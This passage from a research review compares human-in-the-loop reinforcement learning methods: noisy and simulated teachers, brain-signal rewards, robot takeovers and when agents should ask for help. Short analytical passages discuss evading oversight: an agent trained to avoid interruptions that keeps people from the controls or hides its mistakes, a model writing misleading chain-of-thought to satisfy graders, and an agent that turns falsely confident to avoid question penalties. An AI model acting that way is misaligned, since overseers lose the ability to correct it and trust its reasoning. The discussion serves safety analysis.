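Advise needs an estimate of C, and the estimate will usually be somewhat wrong for a real person. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates with a teacher who was 80% correct and commented on half the steps. When the agent's estimate was 55%, it learned about as slowly as without a teacher. When the estimate was 100%, it learned faster than with the correct value.

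Griffith and colleagues warn that this surprising result may not hold elsewhere. An agent that trusts its teacher too much can settle on a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare. If the teacher mistakenly labels the best action "wrong" once, an agent that assumes a C of 0.8 still gives the action a 20% chance of being good. An agent that assumes 0.99 gives it a 1% chance, so it rarely tries the action again and the teacher rarely gets a chance to correct the label. In the experiment, the teacher gave feedback often enough that most such mistakes could be reversed.

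An agent can learn much less well if it misjudges how accurate its trainers are. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) used eight simulated trainers whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%, each giving feedback on a fifth of the steps in a small Pac-Man game. An agent that estimated each trainer's accuracy during training clearly outperformed both an agent without trainers and one that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate. In tests with a single trainer, a wrong fixed estimate severely harmed performance.

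The same paper points out that a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the agent knows this. Griffith's formula gives the same result, because when C is below 0.5, a "wrong" label raises an action's probability. This works for yes-or-no labels from someone who is wrong about everything, but it doesn't help with a person who is usually right and always mistaken about the ramp, because a single accuracy number can't describe both.

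Another defence is to check advice before following it. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017) combines a deep Q-network with an adviser that may be malicious, and uses a "consensus check" to steer the agent away from bad advice. The check made learning slightly worse when the adviser was accurate.

### The same mistakes used in four ways

Griffith's comparison suggests that identical errors do more harm under some methods than others. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) examined this more directly by giving a Q-learner the same kind of simulated advice in four ways. Three were the alternatives in Griffith's study, and the fourth added the human's signal to the agent's learned Q-values. In each state, the adviser named one action, which got a signal of 10, and the others got −10.

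In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole, random advice on every step made all four methods perform worse than ordinary Q-learning, and control sharing didn't converge. When Yu and colleagues raised the share of correct advice from 50% to 51%, reward shaping did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning.

One percentage point can make a noticeable difference over thousands of steps. Cart-pole has only two actions, and the right one now gets an average added reward of 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2 per step, next to a task reward of 1. But the result averages only 20 runs, and the noise in each reward is 50 times as large as this average added reward, so the difference could partly be luck.

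Overall, errors in feedback did far more harm in cart-pole to action biasing and control sharing, which directly influence the choice of action, than to the methods that change rewards or Q-values. With the first two, wrong advice can immediately become a wrong action. A change to the reward affects the agent through many updates, so random errors have time to cancel out. However, when Yu and colleagues increased the signal from 10 to 100, even a few errors substantially harmed the methods that change rewards or Q-values.

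The ranking doesn't carry over to other tasks. In Yu's version of Pac-Man, with advice on every step and 55% of it correct, the two methods that influence actions did slightly better than the other two, which only matched ordinary Q-learning. In Griffith's version, with the same frequency and accuracy of advice, control sharing was by far the worst. The studies differ in the size of the signal (10 versus 100), the length of training (30,000 episodes versus 300) and how the teacher's influence changes over time, and any of these could explain the reversal.

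The two studies therefore show that the harm from an error depends on how the agent uses feedback. Each study used the same learning algorithm for all its agents, so the results don't show whether the harm also depends on the algorithm. Testing this would require sending the same flawed feedback through one protocol program to several learners, such as a Q-learner and a policy-gradient method. Of the methods compared in the two studies, only reward shaping could run in such a program.

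### A perfect teacher who makes systematic errors

Yu and colleagues also recruited ten volunteers, who each trained the agent five times. A run took 1 to 1.5 hours, and the volunteers gave advice on about 1% of steps. In Pac-Man, agents trained by people outperformed agents trained by the simulated expert on the same schedule, although the expert followed an optimal policy and made no mistakes.

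The expert's feedback was based on only one way to win, so it marked every other winning move as wrong. For example, it seldom suggested moving towards the ghost, while people sometimes did so to reach food sooner. The expert made no random errors, but it made this systematic error whenever there was more than one good move. Griffith and colleagues had avoided the problem by changing the game to penalise all but one of any equally good actions.

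Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that experiments on this kind of policy shaping used simulated teachers, and they call for further tests with people. The usual simulated teacher makes independent random errors, which are the easiest to remove through repetition, so it may make a method look more robust than it would be with human teachers.

Yu and colleagues also found that advice early in training helped far more than advice spread throughout training or given late. An agent with little experience has more to gain from advice, but the experiment exaggerates the advantage because their methods reduced the weight of advice after every episode, so late advice counted for less whatever its quality.

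### Fifty people and ten minutes of feedback

*GUIDE* tested a much larger group of real teachers. Fifty adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm rated an agent by moving a mouse over a window, which gave a number between −1 and 1 at every step. There were three tasks:

- In Bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball and how to steer it, and earned a point for each pin.
- In Find Treasure, it had to find a treasure in a maze that it could see only partly. Each step cost 1 and the treasure was worth 10.
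- In Hide-and-Seek, it had to catch another agent that ran away when it came close, with the same rewards.

The system added each rating to the task reward. In Find Treasure, a step with a rating of 0.65 gave −1 + 0.65 = −0.35. This isn't potential-based shaping, so the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same. If someone rates every exploratory step at 1, the rating cancels the −1 penalty for that step, and the agent has less reason to finish quickly.

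To correct for delay, the system moved each rating back by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other tasks, using the same correction for everyone. People gave feedback for ten minutes, then a neural network trained on their ratings gave feedback for another ten. The agent learned using DDPG, an off-policy deep learning algorithm that can output continuous actions.

In Bowling, feedback made little difference. In the other two tasks, agents with human feedback had success rates up to 30% higher than DDPG without it, and matched DDPG's final performance in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, the system also beat an improved version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. That version learned only from the ratings, not the task reward, so the difference doesn't measure the quality of the feedback.

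To compare better and worse teachers, the study singled out the 15 of its 50 participants who scored highest on six cognitive tests, rather than those who gave the most accurate ratings. The tests included reacting quickly to a change of colour, rotating shapes mentally and recognising a maze from a video. Agents trained by these 15 people did better than the average for all 50. Scores for mental rotation and fitting shapes together best predicted how well the agents did.

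The strength of the connection is unclear because the paper reports a Pearson correlation of 7.522, and a correlation can't be larger than 1. The p-value of 0.001 suggests some relationship. But the high scorers may have differed from the others in speed, attention or understanding of the task, so the comparison can't show which aspect of feedback quality mattered.

### From ratings to comparisons and votes

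*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the ratings from these 50 people to train better reward models for use after they leave. It separately addresses changes in each person's standards over time and differences between people.

The first method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, turns ratings into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, producing 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise, the higher rating wins. The system then trains a reward model on these comparisons with the formula Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips.

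Comparing behaviours, rather than predicting their ratings, helps when someone becomes stricter. Suppose a person rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2 in the second minute, but at 0.1 and −0.3 in the ninth. A model that predicts the ratings themselves will score standing still in minute two above exploring in minute nine. Comparisons within each minute rank exploring above standing still both times. They don't help if the order changes, or if the person consistently prefers the wrong behaviour.

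In the second method, Pref-GUIDE Voting, all 50 individual reward models compare each pair of clips. The average vote becomes a label between 0 and 1, and a new reward model learns from these labels. If 30 models score the first clip higher and 20 score the second higher, the label reflects a slight preference for the first clip rather than a strong one.

The human phase lasted 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 in the other tasks. Training with the reward models then continued for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the others. The scores appear as curves, but the ranking is clear.

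| Agents | Individual comparisons | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| From the 15 highest scorers | Better than GUIDE in all three tasks | Best in all three tasks |
| From all 50 people | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure | Best in all three tasks |

Turning ratings into comparisons therefore worked well for the high scorers but not reliably for everyone. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, voting beat an expert-designed reward based on distances and the area explored.

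Voting uses much more human feedback, since 50 people at ten minutes each is more than eight hours. To check whether the extra data alone explained the result, the researchers also trained one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons. This worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two harder tasks. The researchers suggest that conflicting labels for similar behaviour interfered with the pooled model's training. Recording only which option won each vote, without the margin, also gave worse results than averaging the votes.

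The votes raise some doubt about whether the high scorers gave more accurate feedback. The high scorers made up 30% of the group and cast between 29.9% and 31% of the winning votes, depending on the task, while the 15 lowest scorers cast between 29% and 30%. If the high scorers' models had been much more accurate, they would probably have been on the winning side more often. The high scorers' agents may have done better for another reason, such as feedback that came at more useful moments during the first ten minutes.

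Voting performed similarly for agents from both groups. *Pref-GUIDE* interprets this as robustness to differences between people. That is probably right, but the method's description suggests that all 50 models vote in both cases. If so, the two groups of agents learn from much the same reward, which could also explain the similar performance. Both papers rely on the same 50 people and three games, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

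### Feedback decoded from brain signals

Some feedback is unreliable because a machine has to guess what the person thinks. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used electrical signals from the brain that occur when somebody notices a mistake. A neural network estimates the probability p that such a signal is present, and the agent receives an added reward of 1 − p, multiplied by a weight.

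The weight matters because decoding errors shrink the gap between the average rewards for good and bad actions. Suppose the decoder always outputs 0 or 1. If it is right 80% of the time, a good action earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. If it is right only 60% of the time, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the reward by a larger weight widens the gap but increases the noise by the same factor.

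Kim and colleagues used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make errors in an earlier experiment. The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of them, but barely better than chance for some. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to move a can to a goal without hitting other objects.

| Added reward | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Decoded brain signals | 39% |
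| Hand-designed, based on the ideal path | 54% |

Kim and colleagues call the second and third results comparable. The brain signals clearly helped, but 39% is well below 54%, and results varied widely between runs in both cases.

They then compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The agent learned fastest and reached the highest returns with 0.7, and learned slowly with 0.1. But Griffith's experiments showed that large rewards help when labels are fairly accurate and hurt learning when labels are close to chance. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that a high weight works best when the signal is reliable enough, and propose increasing the weight gradually during training.

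However, the system replayed old brain recordings and nobody watched the simulated arm, so the signals weren't reactions to what the arm did. The study tests whether an agent can learn from signals as noisy as real brain recordings, but not how people's brains would respond to an agent that changes as it learns, or whether they would stop reacting to its mistakes after an hour.

### Takeovers that begin badly

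Many methods treat everything a person does while controlling a robot as correct. *ROVE* (2026) does not make this assumption for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. A supervisor pauses the robot when it is about to fail, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment takes over. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the hand back, because their posture doesn't quite match the robot's and they can't feel what it touches.

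This hesitation is a systematic error, since it tends to occur at the same point in every takeover. More takeovers give the robot more examples of it, and a method that imitates them all will learn to hesitate.

*ROVE* therefore divides each recording into three stages: the robot acting alone, the operator adapting, and the operator making progress. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1, and a failed attempt carries a penalty of 500. The end of the adapting stage also carries a penalty of 500, as if the robot had failed there. If the operator needs another 100 steps to finish the task, the estimated value is about −600 just before this point and about −100 just after it. Behaviour that led to a takeover is thus rated worse than an outright failure, and the operator's hesitation gets no credit for the later recovery.

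A second neural network learns to estimate these values. It leans towards the better outcomes in its data by giving a weight of 0.7 to outcomes above its estimate and 0.3 to those below. If half the recordings from some situation end up at −100 and the other half at −600, the ordinary average is −350, but this network settles at

0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−600) = −250.

The estimate is closer to what a good recovery can achieve, though it still reflects failures. The network also learns from 180 videos per task of people doing the task with their own hands, half of which show failed attempts. These videos can improve how well it estimates partial progress, even though they contain no robot actions.

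The system then labels each short sequence of robot actions as good if it improves the estimated situation more than 70% of the others do, and as bad otherwise. The robot's policy learns from both kinds, with the label as an extra input, and the system steers it towards good sequences when it acts. A poor takeover can therefore serve as an example of what to avoid.

The researchers tested this on wiping marks off a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. Each round also added 69 to 104 new recordings per task, so better use of imperfect takeovers accounts for only part of the gain.

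The comparison with other methods isolates that part better. HG-DAgger, which imitates everything the human does during takeovers, used recordings collected in the same way. On both tasks, it did worse than the original policy, which had learned only from demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated. *ROVE* had the highest average success rate of the methods tested, including one that discarded low-rated behaviour instead of learning from it as a bad example.

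These figures come from 20 trials on the whiteboard and 30 with the toaster. An 80% success rate in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%. The evidence for where to put the 500-point penalty is weaker still. When the researchers moved it from the end of the adapting stage to the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard fell to 50%. They list this as a drop of 30 percentage points from 80%, but they had also lengthened the stretch of actions over which the system measures progress, and that change alone had lowered success to 65%. Moving the penalty therefore accounts for 15 percentage points, or three trials out of 20.

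## What is gained by looking inside the agent?

The only information a protocol program gets about the agent is the actions the agent proposes. Researchers with access to the agent's internals can use more than this, although each kind of access has a rough substitute that works from outside the agent.

| Access to | What a teacher can do with it | Nearest substitute for a protocol program |
|---|---|---|
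| The rule for choosing actions | Make an action more probable at once | Change the reward and wait for the agent to learn |
| The value estimates | Raise or lower the estimate for one action | Give states a potential |
| The stored experience | Record what the person did, so the agent can learn from it | Block every other action until the agent proposes the right one |
| The agent's uncertainty | Ask for help where the agent is unsure | Ask for help when rewards stop improving |

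PIES, for example, needs the first two, because it combines the person's advice with the agent's Q-values whenever the agent chooses an action.

### Feedback that changes the policy directly

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues developed alongside their dog experiment, works on the rule for choosing actions. It builds on actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the value V of each state. After every step, the critic computes

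δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is positive if the step went better than expected. If the critic's values are right, δ on average equals the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. People's feedback roughly follows this advantage too, so COACH drops the critic and puts the person's feedback f in place of δ:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change them to make action a more probable. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and scolding moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying some actions more often than others.

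This suits a trainer whose praise fades. The dog in the example got a 2 for the detour, then a 4, a 1 and a 0 for the shortest route. When it learned by predicting ratings, the fading praise sent it back to the detour. If it instead chooses between the two routes at random, the probability of each can be made proportional to e raised to a learned preference for that route. With even odds at first and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the shortest route falls from 50% to 45% after the praise for the detour. It then rises to 56% after the 4 and to 58% after the 1, because even weak praise strengthens the route, and stays at 58% after the 0.

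COACH also works with some feedback that differs from the advantage. The feedback can be Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for all actions in a state. Subtracting this amount doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. A trainer who rates every action ten points too low makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

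The proof shows convergence only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. It also assumes that the feedback reflects the agent's actual policy, which the trainer has to guess from the agent's behaviour.

On the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts, such as using a ball as a lure to lead the robot to a cylinder. For the lure, the trainer gave a single +4 at the end, which COACH spread over a long stretch of earlier actions. The trainer was a co-author of the paper and knew how the algorithm worked, so the result shows what COACH can do with an expert more than how it would do with the public.

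A protocol program could send the same feedback to L as a reward. A policy-gradient learner with a discount factor of 0 would then make much the same update as COACH, but the program can't choose the learner or its discount factor. With other learners, the outcome depends on how exact the feedback is. The formula for δ is the task reward plus a potential-based reward with φ = V, so a trainer who gave exact advantages for one fixed policy would leave the best behaviour unchanged for any learner. Once the policy improves, however, the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state may differ from the potential added when it arrived. People also tend to give 0 for a step backwards even though its advantage is negative, which is enough to give the agent a net positive reward for walking in circles.

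### Storing what the person did

Current robot systems mostly rely on access to stored experience. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, the method with live takeovers that later systems use as a yardstick. Training goes as follows:

1. A person steers the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them gives a reward when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
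2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The system saves the person's corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the robot's own buffer. The robot's own steps go only into the latter.
5. The learner, an off-policy method, draws half of each training batch from each buffer. Human actions therefore make up at least half of the data, even when the person has controlled only a few steps.

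The person takes over often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because early in training these make the agent overestimate how well it is doing.

They tested HIL-SERL on 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, assembling parts of a shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The robot succeeded in all 100 test trials of every task. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6 hours. This is a remarkable result, although 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

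Imitation learning averaged 49.7% on the same tasks. On ten of them, the method was HG-DAgger, which had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of correction. This comparison shows the benefit of learning from rewards as well as from the person, but not the benefit of access to the agent, because HG-DAgger needs that access too.

To find out how much the live corrections mattered, Luo, Xu and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell from 100% to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three.

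Much of this could run as a protocol program, which could train the classifier, supply its reward and let the person take over. But the program couldn't put the person's corrections in the buffers, so if the person's action completed the task, the agent would credit the reward to its own overridden proposal, as the cup robot did with the stairs.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that trains the agent's value estimate whenever a person takes over, towards 1 for the person's action and towards −1 for the agent's action that it replaced. Ordinary updates then spread these values to earlier steps, and an imitation term keeps the policy close to what the person did. The system uses no task reward. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned to follow a person or to drive forwards without hitting anyone,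 within 15 minutes of training. The method treats the person's actions as optimal, which is reasonable for stopping in front of a pedestrian but less so for threading a belt.

### Turning the start of a takeover into a penalty

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) therefore learns from when the person steps in. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, an action that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.6, so the agent also learns to avoid the earlier actions that lead to a takeover.

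On a real robot arm with a human supervisor, the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It reached 100% success after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets and pauses. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

Luo, Dong and colleagues used a simulated two-legged walker, for which they could vary how good the expert was. Scores were scaled so that a good reference policy gets 100. With an expert that scored only about 20, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger 12. But for RLIF, the expert stepped in according to a separate value function, which could be much better than the expert's own behaviour. When the expert stepped in at random moments, RLIF scored 19. The expert's knowledge reaches the agent through the timing of the interventions, so someone who can't drive well can still teach driving if they recognise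 bad driving.

RLIF is the closest of these methods to an agent-agnostic one. Luo, Dong and colleagues left the learning algorithm unmodified and changed only its data. Most of the idea fits into a protocol program:

```
InterventionReward(s, r):
    a = H(s)
    if a is not "no objection":
        r_next = -1
        return a
    r = r_next
    r_next = 0
    return L(s, r)
```

The variable r_next starts at 0. While the person is in control, the program doesn't call L. When the person lets go, L receives −1 and the robot's current state. The agent is then trained as if its last action had led to that state with a reward of −1, and no discarded proposal is credited with the rescue. Unlike the original method, this version doesn't store the person's own actions, so the original results don't show how well this program would do.

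A weakness of both versions is that any behaviour that never provokes a takeover, including standing still, earns the highest possible return, 0. The person therefore has to treat idleness as a mistake. RLIF also deliberately trains the agent to change its behaviour to avoid interruptions, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. This is useful as long as the agent can only avoid interruptions by doing the job properly. It would be harmful in a robot that could keep the person away from the controls or make its mistakes hard to see.

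### Adjusting values around human actions

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most use of the agent's internals in *ReF-HIL*. They argue that HIL-SERL underuses the information about value in successful demonstrations, and that continually pulling the agent towards human actions stops it from finding better ones.

The first part gives the agent a lower limit for its value estimates. A separate learner, trained mainly on successful human experience, proposes a reference action in each state and estimates its value. If the agent's own estimate for that action is lower, training pushes it up. For example, if the learner's estimate is 0.6, training penalizes an agent estimate of 0.2 but not one of 0.8, so the agent can still learn that the situation is better than the demonstrations suggest. When a person takes over, the system also pushes the values of up to ten of the robot's preceding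 actions below that of the reference action. The person can mark a state as beyond recovery, and the system then assigns it the value of failing for the rest of the attempt.

The second part keeps the agent's choices close to human actions. The system learns a score that is high for actions near those people took in similar states. Among actions that score at least 90% as high as the reference action, the agent looks for the one with the highest learned value. For any other action, the system replaces the learned value with the reference value minus a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the reference action. An action far from anything a person has tried can therefore never look better than the reference, however wrong the agent's estimate of it is.

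Luo, Wang and colleagues gave every method 20 demonstrations per task and tested the trained robots in 60 trials without human help.

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 16.7% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| Fitting a gear | 95% | 38.3% | 6.7% |
| Plugging into a power strip | 91.7% | 5% | 0% |
| Routing two cable branches | 95% | 5% | 0% |

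ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, not counting pretraining. The lower limit on values contributed most. In the cable task, success fell from 95% to 46.7% without this limit, and by 18.3 percentage points without the fence. In the gear task, however, the robot did better without the fence. Adding a pull towards the reference action inside the fence cut success in the cable task from 90% to 45% after about 70 minutes. This supports the argument against constant imitation, although each version had only one training run.

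The figures for HIL-SERL are hard to reconcile with its original paper, where it never failed, or with the 83.67% that *UniIntervene++* reports for it on other tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues adapted the public code to their robot. The original training runs lasted one to six hours, so HIL-SERL may have needed longer here. It may also depend on careful tuning or a skilled operator. Whatever the reason, a method that looks inside the agent can lose nearly all its advantage when a different team sets it up.

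A protocol program can't edit the agent's value estimates, but it could approximate both parts of ReF-HIL. It could train its own value estimate on human demonstrations and use this as a potential. Wiewiora showed that, for learners that store values in a table, this is equivalent to starting the agent with those values. The program could also learn the fence from the person's actions, block proposed actions outside it and send a penalty that grows with the distance. It is not known whether this would train a robot in an hour.

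### When should the agent ask?

An agent that can report its uncertainty can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Two common measures of uncertainty are the disagreement between several networks trained on the same data and the spread of a policy's proposals for the same situation. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes a robot system that uses the uncertainty of its diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, to decide when to bring in a person. A protocol program gets only one proposal at a time. It could call L repeatedly in the same state to measure how much the proposals vary, but L may learn from every call.

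The program can, however, measure whether the agent is making progress. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) proposes a rule called SPARQ that uses only this information. The system tracks a measure such as average reward or distance to the goal. It asks for help if the measure gets worse by more than a set amount or doesn't improve for a set number of steps. The number of questions is limited, and the system must wait after each one before asking another.

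The rule was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. A program played the role of the human and supplied the action when asked. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of question budget used | Questions per success | Return after the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
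| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

Asking selectively halved the number of questions without reducing success. Asking at random did too, with slightly fewer questions and a slightly higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The agent observes the cube's position and outputs a position to reach for, so almost any answer teaches it the same rule. They argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly and would do better in harder tasks, but this experiment can't show that. They didn't test a rule based on uncertainty, and they leave repeated training runs to future work.

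For routine help, the agent's progress can probably replace its uncertainty as the signal for when to ask a person. If a robot keeps failing to line up a part, its results show the problem, and a person can step in a little late without much loss. *UniIntervene++* and its predecessor also rely on signs of stalled progress. A protocol program could use this rule unchanged, although it would again have trouble teaching the agent from an answer that overrides the agent's action.

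Tracking an agent's progress can't replace measuring its uncertainty when the aim is to prevent catastrophic actions. The cup robot may be improving steadily on the day it first reaches the top of the stairs. A measure of its uncertainty could trigger a warning there, because the robot has never been in that spot. Without that measure, the program can partly compensate by recording the states it has passed on and calling the person when a new one looks unfamiliar. This would detect new situations but miss a familiar doorway that still confuses the agent. Neither the record nor the uncertainty measure catches an agent that is confident and wrong.

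### Nobody has compared the two approaches directly

A fair test would keep the task, learning algorithm and human feedback the same, and compare using a protocol program with having access to the agent. There appears to be no such experiment with human teachers. The robot studies mostly compare methods that all need access. *GUIDE* gave people's ratings to a standard learner as rewards, but its comparison with TAMER also changed whether the agent received the task reward.

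The closest thing to a test is Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, which used a simulated teacher. Advise, which needs access to the agent, beat reward shaping, which doesn't, in three of the four conditions and did slightly worse in the other. But Advise was also given the teacher's accuracy, and the experiment covers only one small game and a form of shaping that has no guarantee.

The size of the benefit from access is therefore unknown, but one cause of it is clear. The robot methods that learn from takeovers all record the person's actions as the person's, and L has no input for this. Adding one input for the executed action to the agent interface would remove much of the difference for off-policy learners, without revealing anything about how the agent works.

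### Reasons to stay outside

Methods that use an agent's internals have to be rebuilt when those internals change. HIL-SERL needs an off-policy learner with a replay buffer, and COACH needs a policy whose probabilities it can adjust. *Semantics-to-Contact* lists several recent projects that adapt human-in-the-loop training to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Luo, Wang and colleagues plan to adapt ReF-HIL to these models too. Abel and colleagues predicted this kind of adaptation work when they argued for keeping teaching methods separate from learners.

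Some newer methods put part of the teaching outside the agent for the same reason. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses advice such as "more to the left". A network learns to predict this advice for any state and action, then repeatedly adjusts the agent's proposed action until the suggested change is very small. The network sits between the trained policy and the robot, so it works with any kind of policy. During training, it guided exploration with about a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad ratings needed in a billiards game, and about a tenth as many in a navigation task. Programs supplied these labels. The agent also stored the corrected actions during training, so only the use after training is fully agent-agnostic.

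Looking inside the agent is sometimes impossible. A company that rents a model from its developer, or buys a robot with a sealed controller, may be able to see the agent's outputs and filter its actions but not read its value estimates or edit its memory. A Blocker still works in these cases. Methods that train the agent through rewards work only if it continues to learn from rewards.

The last reason applies even to developers with full access. Some language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading it can reveal misbehaviour that the final answer hides. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this may be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but is also fragile. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader and no longer reflects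 what it is doing. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a post about training runs in which automated graders scored the chain of thought by mistake, OpenAI calls this one of the clearest risks. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

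This is an argument against rewarding internal signals, not against reading them. It doesn't count against COACH or HIL-SERL, which write to the agent's policy or memory without grading anything internal. It does apply to an agent that asks for help when it is unsure and is penalized for every question, as agents are under SPARQ. If the system measured uncertainty by the spread of the policy's probabilities, the agent could avoid the penalty by putting nearly all the probability on one action, whether or not that action was right. It would then stop asking questions, and the person would lose the signal that told them when to look.
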